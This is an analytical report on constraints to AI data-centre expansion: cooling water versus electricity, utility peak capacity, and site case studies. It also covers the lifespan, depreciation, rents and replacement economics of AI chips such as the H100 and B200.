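Inside the building, air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger without using up any water. Operators choose between using more water and using more electricity when they release that heat outdoors. A cooling tower lets part of the warm water evaporate, which cools the rest. A dry cooler uses fans to blow outdoor air across pipes of warm liquid. If the air is too hot, chillers (large refrigeration machines) have to cool the liquid further, which takes a lot of electricity. A hybrid system uses dry cooling for most of the year and evaporates water on hot days.

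Companies often describe new sites as "closed loop", a term that covers only the liquid circulating indoors. These sites may still evaporate water outdoors. Meta says its Lebanon campus will recirculate its cooling liquid and use no water for most of the year, but it contracted for 8 million gallons a day.

A dry cooler can only bring the liquid to within a few degrees of the outdoor air temperature. Evaporation can cool it further, towards the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature air can reach when water evaporates into it. On an afternoon at 38°C and 20% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21°C. Air-cooled servers need a cooling loop at around 29°C. A cooling tower could supply that, but a dry cooler would need chillers as well.

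The newest AI chips make dry cooling easier because they can be cooled with liquid at around 40°C, which a dry cooler can supply on all but the hottest days. But air still removes 20% or more of the heat from a liquid-cooled rack, and the air-cooled part needs lower temperatures. The power used by a dry cooler's fans also rises with roughly the cube of their speed, so running them twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Evaporating a little water on hot days lets them run slower. In Wisconsin, Microsoft asked for water only to cool its non-AI servers.

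The table compares ranges from *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper by COMPASS (a research group at the University of Texas at Austin), with those from *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* by Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026).

| Method | Litres per kWh, COMPASS | PUE, COMPASS | Litres per kWh, Akinade and colleagues | PUE relative to a tower, Akinade and colleagues |
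|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | 1.7–2.5 | 1.30–1.35 | 2.0–4.0 | 1 |
| Hybrid | 0.5–1.5 | 1.15–1.25 | 0.3–1.5 | 1.10–1.20 |
| Dry cooling | 0–0.04 | 1.4–1.8 | About 0 | 1.25–1.40 |

The sources differ on whether a hybrid cooling system uses more or less power than a cooling tower, partly because they describe different designs. COMPASS pairs evaporation with heat pumps, at three times the capital cost of a plain tower.

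Both sets of figures make dry cooling look worse than some companies' own reports do. Among several large US operators that Han and colleagues compare, one evaporates 1.13 litres per kilowatt-hour and has a yearly PUE of 1.09, while another evaporates 0.14 litres and has a PUE of 1.08. Their climates and buildings differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cooling method. But an operator can evidently avoid most of the water use with little extra electricity over a year.

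### Trading water for computing power

The choice of cooling matters most in the hottest hour, when the grid connection is closest to its limit. Suppose a site with a 1 GW connection has a PUE in that hour of 1.15 with evaporative cooling and 1.35 with dry cooling. It would have 870 MW for computing with evaporative cooling and 741 MW with dry cooling, a difference of 129 MW, or 15%.

Those two values are illustrative, and operators rarely publish PUE for the hottest hour. The nearest measured comparison is between two Google sites in Nevada. The site that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has a yearly average PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the site that relies on it. Amazon says evaporative cooling at its planned Louisiana campuses will reduce electricity demand by 25% to 35% at the summer peak, but it isn't clear whether this refers to the whole site or only the cooling equipment. The last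 two rows of the table show the large difference between these interpretations.

| Basis | Computing with evaporation | Computing with dry cooling | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: PUE of 1.15 or 1.35 | 870 MW | 741 MW | 15% |
| Han and colleagues' assumption: PUE 0.15 higher | 870 MW | 769 MW | 12% |
| Google in Nevada, starting from a PUE of 1.09 | 917 MW | 833–862 MW | 6–9% |
| Amazon's claim, if it covers only cooling | 870 MW | 813–833 MW | 4–7% |
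| Amazon's claim, if it covers the whole site | 870 MW | 565–652 MW | 25–35% |

If Amazon's claim refers to the whole site, it implies a PUE of 1.5 to 1.8 with dry cooling, which is hard to believe for a modern site. The Nevada figures are the best evidence. They probably understate the gap between the two sites in the hottest hour, because they average over cool months when neither site needs much extra cooling. They may overstate the gap for the newest chips, which can be cooled with warmer liquid.

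A site's average PUE is also a poor guide to its cooling load at any given moment. At the Marconi100 supercomputer in Italy, cooling power correlated only weakly with computing power (0.22). In *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation*, Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that a calculation assuming a fixed ratio between the two was off by 96 kW on average. Their model, which also tracks the outdoor temperature and the cooling controls, cut the error to 24 kW.

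A water shortage therefore usually reduces computing power, but not necessarily all year. A developer could install 870 MW of computing equipment and slow it down to 741 MW in hot hours. Hybrid systems typically evaporate water for 5% to 15% of the year. Slowing the equipment by the full 15% during all of those hours would reduce the site's yearly computing by only 0.7% to 2.2%. Even at 40% of the year, which Han and colleagues give as the limit for hot climates, the reduction would be 6%. The loss is much larger if the developer sizes the site for the worst hour and never installs the extra chips.

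Han and colleagues argue that water can be a cheap substitute for power plants. They estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 MW of IT power needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of water capacity, which would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million. Evaporative cooling would save 30 MW of generating capacity, worth $37 million in the South and $71 million in the Northeast. But they get 30 MW by assuming that sites use only half the power capacity they reserve. If a site uses all of it, the saving is 15 MW, worth $19 million to $35 million, and water is no longer clearly cheaper.

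Evaporative cooling is easier to justify when a developer can't get more power at any price. If it improves PUE as much as Han and colleagues assume, it frees about 100 MW of a 1 GW connection for computing. Epoch AI estimates that a developer pays $8.5 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT power, which makes the freed power worth roughly $860 million a year. By Han and colleagues' figures, the water works would have a one-time cost of $40 million to $870 million. Even at the top of that range, the developer would recover the cost within about a year, if the town could build the works in time.

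### Why the hottest day matters more than the year

A water utility has to size its treatment plant, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. A user's peaking factor is its highest daily use divided by its average daily use. Figures that Han and colleagues collected show that data centres have unusually high peaking factors.

| Users | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users combined | 1.5–2.5 | Typical range |
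| The Dalles, Oregon, mostly a Google site with cooling towers | 2.2 | Measured for the whole supply zone |
| Data centres across Northern Virginia | 3.5–3.7 | Estimated from utility data |
| Meta, Lebanon | At least 6.3 | Inferred from its allocation |
| One large data centre in Iowa | About 6.5 | Monthly readings, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Data centres in the Prince William Water area, Virginia | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
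| Microsoft, Wisconsin | Over 30 | Planned |

The Wisconsin site is projected to use an average of 23,000 gallons of water a day, but the amount requested for its peak day is 700,000 gallons. At that peak rate, it would use a year's water in 12 days. The local utility would have to build enough capacity for the peak and leave much of it idle for the rest of the year.

A high peaking factor can be misleading, though, because it also rises when the average falls. The Iowa site evaporated 0.19 litres per kilowatt-hour over 2022, 84% less than the 1.2 litres that Han and colleagues assume for cooling towers. On its peak day it evaporated an estimated 0.86 litres, about a third of the 2.6 that a tower with a peaking factor of 2.2 would have needed, even though the hybrid's peaking factor was much higher. Utilities need to know the peak in gallons, but few operators publish it.

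Water storage helps only with short peaks. A tank can cover a hot afternoon, but supplying Lebanon's full allocation through a month-long heatwave would take 240 million gallons.

Many towns have little water capacity to spare. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 million gallons a day more than their peak demand. Even those serving more than 500,000 people had only 9.4 million to spare, little more than Meta's allocation in Lebanon. The survey is old, but Han and colleagues think conditions are similar or worse now. Utilities also can't offer capacity they have already promised to someone else. In California, a system can be legally full when its customers use less than 70% of what it could deliver.

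### How much capacity the United States might need

Han and colleagues estimate how much new water capacity American data centres will need between 2024 and 2030. They include hyperscale operators (the largest technology companies) and colocation operators (which rent out space), but not smaller facilities such as companies' own server rooms. They start from the 2024 sustainability reports of five hyperscale operators, which account for about 86% of their market, and seven colocation operators, which account for about 22% of theirs. The average, weighted by computing energy, was 0.55 litres of water evaporated per kilowatt-hour at the hyperscale sites and 0.65 at the colocation sites.

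The calculation then assumes that computing energy grows by 21% to 32% a year, depending on the scenario and type of operator, using Berkeley Lab's 2024 projections. To get from yearly use to peak capacity, Han and colleagues apply a peaking factor of 4.5 to the whole industry. In the high-growth case, data centres take in 146.7 billion gallons in 2030:

146,700 million gallons ÷ 365 × 4.5 = 1,809 million gallons a day

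Data centres would need about 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity, on top of the 357 million they needed in 2024. The low-growth case gives 697 million. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons on an average day, but the data centre figures add up peak demands, so this comparison makes data centres look larger. Those peaks would also fall on different days in different regions.

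If water use per kilowatt-hour falls by 10% a year, the new capacity needed drops to 227 to 604 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues reviewed 17 water projects and chose a cost range of $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day of capacity. The total is $7 billion to $58 billion if water use per kilowatt-hour stays the same, and $2 billion to $24 billion if it falls. Even at $58 billion, the new water capacity for the whole country would cost only slightly more than one 1 GW data centre.

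The peaking factor is the weakest part of the estimate, since the result is proportional to it. Han and colleagues derived 4.5 by adding a 25% margin to estimates for Northern Virginia. With a factor of 3, new capacity would be 465 to 967 million gallons a day, and with 6 it would be 930 to 1,935 million. Water use per kilowatt-hour is also uncertain. If Han and colleagues use modelled values from Xiao and colleagues (2025, *Nature Sustainability*) instead of the companies' reported figures, the new capacity needed rises to between 1,767 and 3,730 million gallons a day. The reported figures are probably better because companies measured many of them at working sites, though some are estimates and they cover colocation operators poorly.

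Water use per kilowatt-hour will probably fall, because new sites increasingly cool with warm liquid and evaporate no water for most of the year. But this would also raise the average peaking factor (the ratio of peak to average water use), so the water supply capacity needed would fall less than yearly use.

### The burden on one town

National totals don't show whether a particular town can serve a particular site. Akinade and colleagues propose an index of the burden on the host utility, which they call Water Consumption Impact:

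burden = average daily intake ÷ utility's maximum daily capacity × share evaporated × peaking factor

The estimate for Lebanon uses an average intake of 4.81 million litres a day, of which 77% evaporates, and a peaking factor of 6.3. On its peak day, the site would evaporate 23.3 million litres. The existing utility can deliver 17.4 million litres a day, so the burden would be 134% of its capacity.

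Across ten American sites, the burden ranges from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, to 134% in Lebanon. A dry climate is a poor predictor of whether the local water system can serve a data centre. Henderson is in a desert, but its regional water system is so large that Google's data centre barely affects it. The Dalles is near the huge Columbia River, but its utility is small, so the burden from Google's site there is 49%. In Memphis, where xAI built Colossus, the burden would stay below 5.2% until 2035 even if the site's water use grew 13% a year.

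The 134% figure compares the planned demand of an unfinished campus with the utility's capacity before its expansion. The burden is 25% when measured against the 25 million gallons a day that the utility is adding for the surrounding development zone. The peaking factors are rough. Six of the ten are default values, and the one for Council Bluffs, Iowa, comes from a data centre in West Des Moines, in the same state.

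The index also understates the load on pipes because it counts only the water that evaporates. A utility has to deliver all the water a site takes in, including what the site later discharges. Lebanon's allocation of 8 million gallons (30.3 million litres) is 174% of the old capacity.

Akinade and colleagues project that demand growing 13% a year would exceed the utility's whole capacity by 2029 in Council Bluffs and in Mayes County, Oklahoma. They assume that utilities build nothing in the meantime, so the date is best read as a deadline for expansion. Shaolei Ren co-wrote both this study and the earlier one by Han and colleagues, which supplied several of its inputs, so the two are not independent evidence.

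### Sites that water delayed or changed

Meta's campus in Lebanon shows how water can delay full operation even at a site with money and land. The utility expects to deliver the full 8 million gallons a day in 2031, after about six years of work. Han and colleagues say the campus may not be able to run at full capacity until then. They put its share of the water and sewage investment at about $270 million, less than 1% of the typical cost of a 1 GW data centre. Paying more could hardly have removed the delay, because the work takes years. But the campus should need no water for most of the year, so a shortage before 2031 would mainly reduce its computing on hot days.

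In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre developer asked in 2025 for about 6 million gallons of water a day, which could have used up all the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority told *The New York Times*. Akinade and colleagues list the project as blocked, while Han and colleagues say only that the existing system couldn't accommodate it. The county expects water rates to rise 33% over two years to pay for new capacity, compared with a usual increase of about 2% a year.

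Google switched a data centre planned for Uruguay from evaporative to air cooling after the country's worst drought in 70 years and public opposition to the centre's expected use of 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day.

Supplying water can also raise a frontier site's costs without changing how the site is cooled. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage are building a Stargate data centre in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town with less than 2 million gallons a day to spare. A request for 1.2 million gallons a day reportedly led to more than $100 million in upgrades at the developer's expense. According to early reports, the water was for cooling on the hottest days, but the developer later told the state that it was for fighting fires.

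Some towns would need a new source of water. Google's project in Botetourt County, Virginia, starts with 2 million gallons a day and could grow to 8 million. According to county records, the expansion would limit water for other development and require new supplies. Finding and developing a source can take 20 years or more. In The Dalles, Google used about a third of the city's water by 2024. The city wants to enlarge its reservoir, but the reservoir is on federal land, so it needs federal approval or a change in the law.

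### Does the shortage feed on itself?

Akinade and colleagues connect these effects in a loop. Data centres strain a utility, which then can't supply new ones. Developers switch to dry cooling, which uses more electricity on hot days. The extra demand strains the grid, leaves less power for computing, and makes power plants use more water. Developers then move to less suitable places, where they cause more strain. The loop is reinforcing, so the original problem grows each time round. It also slows the growth of computing, because each step makes capacity harder to add.

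There is good evidence of a switch to dry cooling. Google chose it in Uruguay, and southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. In Loudoun Water's service area in Northern Virginia, data centres with about 4,000 MW of IT power drew at most 10.9 million gallons of water in a day in 2024, since most rely on dry cooling. Han and colleagues calculate that they would need 20 to 50 million gallons a day if all of them used evaporation, but the utility had less than 30 million to spare. Their low water use therefore partly reflects the utility's limited capacity, although many operators may have chosen dry cooling anyway.

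Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling uses water, but less than dry cooling saves on site. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies in which a data centre's indirect water use, mostly for generating its electricity, is 2.4 to 12 times its direct use. With average direct use of 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, the top of that range is about 4.3 litres. If dry cooling needs an extra 0.15 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of computing, power plants use up to 0.65 litres more. For the same computing, an efficient hybrid system would have evaporated about 1 litre on site on its peak day, and a cooling tower more than twice that. Power plants also draw mostly on rivers and other untreated sources rather than a town's drinking water.

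Chip factories also use a lot of water, but this affects where manufacturers can make chips more than where developers can run them. Data on the factories' water use are scarce. Apple attributes more than 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain, but it mainly sells phones and computers, so its figure is weak evidence about AI servers.

There is little evidence that developers move to worse places. Akinade and colleagues point to Virginia developers expanding into the Great Lakes region, which has far more water. Extra summer demand also matters less for firm capacity in regions such as PJM, where the risk of a power shortage is shifting to winter mornings, when dry coolers use little electricity.

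AI could also help utilities save water. American systems lose about 6 billion gallons of treated water a day, mostly through leaks, and an AI pilot project cut losses by 15%. The same improvement nationwide would save 900 million gallons a day, which is within the range of new capacity that Han and colleagues say data centres will need. Repaired leaks save water even on the hottest days. But the savings help only if they occur in the town that hosts the data centre, and Akinade and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study in which such savings had offset a data centre's water use at full scale.

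### How much of a limit is water?

Data centres use little of the nation's water, and sceptics can add that they could always switch to dry cooling. Even if water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level, Han and colleagues expect data centres to take only 0.6% to 1.1% of the water withdrawn by public systems in 2030. Because so much of it evaporates, they would account for a larger share, 4% to 7%, of the water that public systems don't get back. State figures can be unreliable. COMPASS puts water use by Texas data centres in 2025 at 5 billion gallons for cooling and electricity generation together, but elsewhere in the paper at 50 billion for cooling alone.

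Data centres' small share of national water use doesn't help a town whose treatment plant is full, since moving water over long distances is rarely practical. But developers can choose another town, and many don't seem to treat a dry climate as an obstacle. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis in which two thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. They conclude that water isn't a major factor in choosing sites. The consultancy E3 expects water to become more important than access to power within five years. That seems unlikely for frontier sites, because a developer can replace most of the cooling water with electricity but still needs electricity to run the chips.

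The sceptics' best argument is that new sites can use dry cooling, and warm-liquid cooling strengthens it with each generation of chips. It shows that water will seldom stop a new site. But dry cooling uses more electricity. Where power is scarce, this reduces computing capacity by perhaps 5% to 15% in the hottest hours, and by much less over a year if the site can slow down when necessary. For new sites, the water limit is therefore best counted as part of the power limit.

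Existing sites have less choice in how they cool their chips. An operator that built cooling towers can't replace them with dry coolers in the middle of a drought, and its grid connection may be too small for the extra electricity that dry coolers need. Thames Water, Britain's largest water utility, has discussed restricting data centres' water use during the hottest periods. If a utility imposed such limits, a site without backup cooling would have to slow or shut off its chips.

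## How long AI chips last and what replacing them does to growth

Chips don't last nearly as long as the buildings that house them. Microsoft said in October 2026 that it expects its data centres to last 25 years, up from 15, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects data centres to last more than 30 years, but chips and servers only five to six. One building will therefore house about five sets of chips, and every replacement uses chips that could have gone to a new site.

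How much this slows growth depends on service life, the time from a chip's installation to its retirement. People often confuse physical failure, when the chip breaks, accounting life and economic life. Accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch the chip off or use its power for a newer one. Economic life probably determines when most chips retire, but companies publish only accounting lives.

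### How often chips fail

A single AI chip is fairly reliable, but a large cluster has so many that something is nearly always broken. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a best case of one failure every 56.6 hours for 3,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). That works out to one failure per chip every 19 years. At the same rate, a 1 GW site with 480,000 chips would have a failure every 21 minutes.

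Most of these failures interrupt the work but leave the chip usable. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an early large language model, on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, it had to restart the run more than 105 times in about 60 days. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites a finding that dealing with failures took 56% of that run's training time. Developers limit the lost time by saving checkpoints, but saving them also takes time.

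*ReviveMoE* also cites IBM, which found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many faults needing repair by the manufacturer. If each failure had destroyed the equipment, between a fifth and nearly half of it would have been gone within a year, and cloud companies could not have kept chips for as long as they have. Microsoft retired its K80, P100 and P40 chips seven to nine years after their launch, and its V100s after about seven and a half, according to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*. Ornn sells products tied to the price of computing, so it has an interest in the subject, but the retirement dates are easy to check. Counting from launch overstates the life of an average chip, because Microsoft bought many of them well after launch.

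Newer chips may not last as long as older ones. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that heat and electrical stress wear them out sooner, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Nvidia's H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100. But memory errors are a small part of the problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer and found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. H100s have only been on sale for about four years, so nobody yet knows how many will last eight.

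Failures mainly require a developer to buy spare chips. Cui estimates that a large system needs 5% to 20% more capacity to cover for broken equipment, or about a quarter of that if each machine works 99.9% of the time. The spares make a given amount of computing more expensive, but they don't slow annual growth unless the failure rate keeps rising.

### Accounting lives and Burry's charge

If a company spends $1 billion on servers and assumes that they last six years, it records an expense of $167 million a year, compared with $333 million if it assumes three years. The company spends the same cash on the same servers either way, but assuming a longer life raises its reported profits in the early years.

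*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the depreciation assumptions in the latest annual reports of five large GPU buyers. None of the reports lists GPUs separately, so the figures cover servers of all kinds.

| Company | Assumed server life | Latest change | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 years | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 years in 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation |
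| Meta | 5–5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 years in 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation |
| Alphabet | About 6 years | None in the latest report | |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | None in the latest report | |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years in 2023 | $20 million less in total expenses |

Amazon raised the assumed life of its equipment from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and from five to six in 2024, according to its annual report. A year later it went back to five for some equipment, citing the pace of development in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate on the same day. The two companies have similar technology but moved in opposite directions, which suggests that these estimates involve a lot of judgement. Meta's change added $2.6 billion, or about 4%, to its 2025 profit of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big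 Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crisis, thinks these lives are far too long. He believes companies actually replace this hardware every two to three years, according to National Law Review. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

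Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen chips last that long. Burry answered that a chip in use isn't necessarily profitable, and compared old chips to the ageing planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush (Webull). Microsoft's Satya Nadella says software can keep old hardware productive. His finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that customers had already signed contracts covering most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*). Such contracts move the risk from Microsoft to the customer, who may be paying for an outdated chip in its sixth year.

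Rajgopal, an accounting professor, points out that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment. It may also need to spend heavily to keep up with competitors while its old chips still work. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because the companies don't show depreciation separately in their income statements. A new American rule will require them to, but most companies won't have to comply until 2028.

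A company can run a chip for years after its book value reaches zero. But giving chips a shorter life in the accounts could still slow growth, because it would lower profits and might make investors less willing to pay for the next data centre.

### What older chips still earn

Developers tend to move aging chips to less demanding work. For five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 of 2017, Epoch AI measured the time from a design's release to the last of the ten largest training runs that used it. The median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that chips can be used to train large models for 18 months to three years, and then for lighter work for several more years. Both estimates can be right, because Epoch AI counts from the design's release and many chips go into service a year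 or more later.

Rents are the best public evidence of what old chips are worth. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By August, H100s rented for nearly $3 an hour, according to figures from the research firm Silicon Data reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Until late 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to fall as newer chips arrived.

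Even the A100, launched in 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January. The size of the increases is less certain because press reports of the same Ornn data differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a 35% rise for the H100 since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. In Ornn's data, H100 rents fell by about 23% in the first quarter before recovering, while SemiAnalysis's contract prices were rising.

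An H100 rented out all year at $3 an hour earns about $26,000. A high-end GPU costs $20,000 to $30,000 without the rest of the server, according to City AM's *Half of AI's most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*. H100s that went into service in 2023 can still earn a large part of their purchase price each year, which is hard to reconcile with an economic life of two or three years. SemiAnalysis also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them into 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that weak rents counted against Nvidia's claim of strong demand for old chips, and by the same reasoning the rents of 2026 support that claim.

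Burry may still be right about chips bought in 2026. High rents partly reflect a shortage, and Rajgopal warns that prices swing with shortages and gluts. In 2030, a chip installed now will compete with designs that don't exist yet, and supply may be plentiful by then.

Sellers in China seem to expect old chips to keep earning for years. In September 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* recorded an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, while the highest monthly rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. A buyer would need 40 months of that rent to recover the purchase price. The asking price was a single quote, and SMM cautions against reading much into it.

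### When to retire a chip

According to Fortune, an investment manager named Brightman considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers operating costs and yearly depreciation. This is a good test of whether buying a chip was worthwhile, but a poor rule for deciding when to switch it off, because depreciation reflects money the owner has already spent.

If a site has spare power, the owner should keep a chip as long as its revenue exceeds its running cost. An H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power. At Epoch AI's electricity price, average load and PUE for a typical American site, the electricity costs:

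1.453 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 per kWh = $0.10 an hour

An H100 that rents for $3 an hour earns 30 times as much as its electricity costs. Even if staff, repairs and the building cost another five times the electricity bill, the rent could fall by 80% before running the chip lost money. If a data center has spare power, its chips should therefore keep running until they break or almost nobody wants them.

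When power is scarce, an old chip also takes up electricity that a better chip could use. The owner should then replace it once:

extra yearly revenue per kilowatt > yearly capital cost per kilowatt of the new chip

Running costs per kilowatt are about the same for both chips, so they cancel out. In August 2026, Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour. Its IT power should be close to the 2,090 watts of the GB200, which belongs to the same generation. The yearly revenue per kilowatt is then:

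H100: $3 × 8,760 hours ÷ 1.453 kW = $18,100

B200: $5.65 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2.09 kW = $23,700

Replacing the H100 would bring in an extra $5,600 per kilowatt each year. At City AM's prices, the new GPU alone would cost $1,900 to $2,900 per kilowatt a year over five years, before interest and the rest of the server. An upper limit is about $7,900, the yearly cost per kilowatt that Epoch AI's figures imply for a whole data centre, including the building but not electricity. The real cost lies between these figures, so an owner who rents out H100s would roughly have broken even by replacing them.

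The answer changes a lot with the date and with how the owner uses the chip. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. It includes a comparison, based on spring rents from Tunguz, with the H200, an improved H100 that should need about as much power.

| Old and new chip | Basis for the comparison | Extra value per kilowatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and B200 | Ornn rents, spring 2026 | $1,800 |
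| H100 and B200 | Silicon Data rents, August 2026 | $5,600 |
| H100 and B200 | Silicon Data rents, January 2026 | $8,900 |
| H100 and GB200 | Rated arithmetic, valued at August's H100 rent | $13,700 |
| H100 and GB200 | Inference 4–5 times as fast, valued at August's H100 rent | $32,000–45,000 |

Replacing H100s with B200s was more attractive in January than in August because H100 rents rose by about half between those months, while B200 rents rose by less than a fifth. A general shortage of computing capacity thus extends the life of old chips, even at sites that are short of power. These rents are uncertain. Ornn put the B200's rent at $2.31 an hour in early March, while Silicon Data put it at almost $5 at the start of the year.

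A frontier developer that runs its own models cares about how much work a chip does, so the last two rows fit its situation better. A GB200 is rated for 76% more arithmetic per watt than an H100. For inference, Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts its speed at four to five times that of an H100, or roughly three times as much work per watt. At either figure, a developer that can't get more power should replace its H100s quickly. But the advantage depends on the task. SemiAnalysis says very large models run best on the newest systems, while H100s can still offer the best value for some training.

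The owner can move or sell the old chips if another site has spare power. They leave the world's total only when nobody will pay to run them.

### How much new supply replacement absorbs

Suppose shipments of chips grow at a steady rate g each year, and every chip lasts exactly L years. The chips that retire this year are those shipped L years ago, when shipments were smaller by a factor of (1+g)^L. So:

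retirements ÷ shipments = (1+g)^−L

| Growth of shipments | Life of 3 years | Life of 5 years | Life of 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 60% a year | 24% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% a year | 36% | 19% | 9% |
| 20% a year | 58% | 40% | 28% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The power of the world's AI data centres grew by about 60% in 2026. Smith and colleagues assume that chips last five years on average. If that is right and shipments, measured in watts, grow at the same 60% rate, only a tenth of new supply replaces retired chips and the rest adds to the total. If shipments grow by 20% a year, two-fifths of new supply goes to replacement.

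The formula assumes that all chips last equally long. If half lasted three years and half seven, the average would still be five, but at 100% growth replacement would take 7% of shipments instead of 3%. At 20% growth the difference is small, 43% instead of 40%.

Replacement also takes up a rising share of shipments for several years after shipments stop growing. If shipments grow 60% a year until 2030 and then stay flat, and chips last five years, the share that goes to replacement is 15% in 2031, 24% in 2032, 39% in 2033, 63% in 2034 and 100% in 2035. From 2035, the number of chips in use would no longer rise, even though manufacturers would still be shipping as many each year as in 2030.

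Computing power would keep growing even then, because each new chip does more than the one it replaces. Epoch AI finds that efficiency improves 40% a year, so a chip that retires after five years did less than a fifth as much computing per watt as its replacement. If watts grow 20% a year, the chips being retired equal 40% of new shipments by electrical power but only 7% by computing power.

### Replacement when the power supply is fixed

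A site that can't get more electricity can still grow by replacing chips. Suppose a site has five vintages of chips, one from each of the last five years, and each vintage draws a fifth of the power. Every year the owner replaces the oldest vintage with new chips that draw the same power. If efficiency improves 40% a year, the oldest chips after a replacement are 1.4 times as efficient as the oldest chips a year earlier, and the same is true of the other four vintages. The site's computing power therefore grows 40% a year as long as chips keep improving at that rate.

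This is much slower than the fourfold yearly growth in training compute of recent years, but still substantial. At the lower rate of 26% a year that Epoch AI found for a broader set of chips, compute would also grow by 26% a year on a fixed power supply.

Replacing chips sooner raises the level of computing power without changing its growth rate. If the newest vintage has an efficiency of 1, the average across the site is:

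five-year life: (1 + 0.71 + 0.51 + 0.36 + 0.26) ÷ 5 = 0.57

three-year life: (1 + 0.71 + 0.51) ÷ 3 = 0.74

If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, replacing chips after three years instead of five gives a site 30% more computing power on the same electricity. This is a one-time gain, equal to about nine months of growth at that rate. Keeping chips for seven years instead of five would reduce the site's computing power by about a fifth. If efficiency improves by only 26% a year, the gain from switching to three years is 22%.

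The gain is expensive because an owner who replaces chips every three years instead of every five has to replace 67% more of them each year. Across the roughly 46 GW of AI data centres that now exist, this would raise replacement from about 9 GW of equipment a year to about 15 GW, almost as much as all AI data centres added in 2026. Early replacement on that scale would compete with new sites for chips, so it makes sense only where power is scarcer than chips.

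### New chips every year, and halls built for old ones

Chipmakers now release new designs so often that almost any chip soon looks dated. Amazon's Trainium3, which started shipping in early 2026, offers 30% to 40% better value for money than Trainium2. In his letter to shareholders that spring, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected its successor in about 18 months, and customers had already reserved much of the successor's supply.

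Nadella's answer is to buy some chips every year. A developer that filled a site all at once and replaced everything after five years would have the same average efficiency as one that replaced a fifth of its chips each year. But its chips would go from being the best available to being about a quarter as efficient as the newest ones in their final year. Spreading purchases avoids this swing, but it means the developer never has a site with only the newest chips, which a large training run might need.

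The fixed-power calculation also assumes that new chips fit into the old building. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs liquid cooling and up to 142 kW, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. SMM reports that server cabinets in China are moving from 7–10 kW to 20 kW. A hall with 1,000 cabinets of 10 kW each has 10 MW for computing, enough for 70 GB300 racks. The new racks would fill less than a tenth of the floor positions, but each would need as much power and cooling in a single position as 14 old cabinets.

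The owner therefore has to install coolant pipes and heavier electrical equipment, and the part of the hall under conversion does no computing. If a conversion took up six months of each replacement cycle, the site would lose 10% of its potential computing with a five-year cycle and 17% with a three-year one. The benefit of the shorter cycle would fall from 30% to about 20%. A hall already built for liquid cooling should lose much less time, unless the next generation of racks again exceeds what the hall can support.

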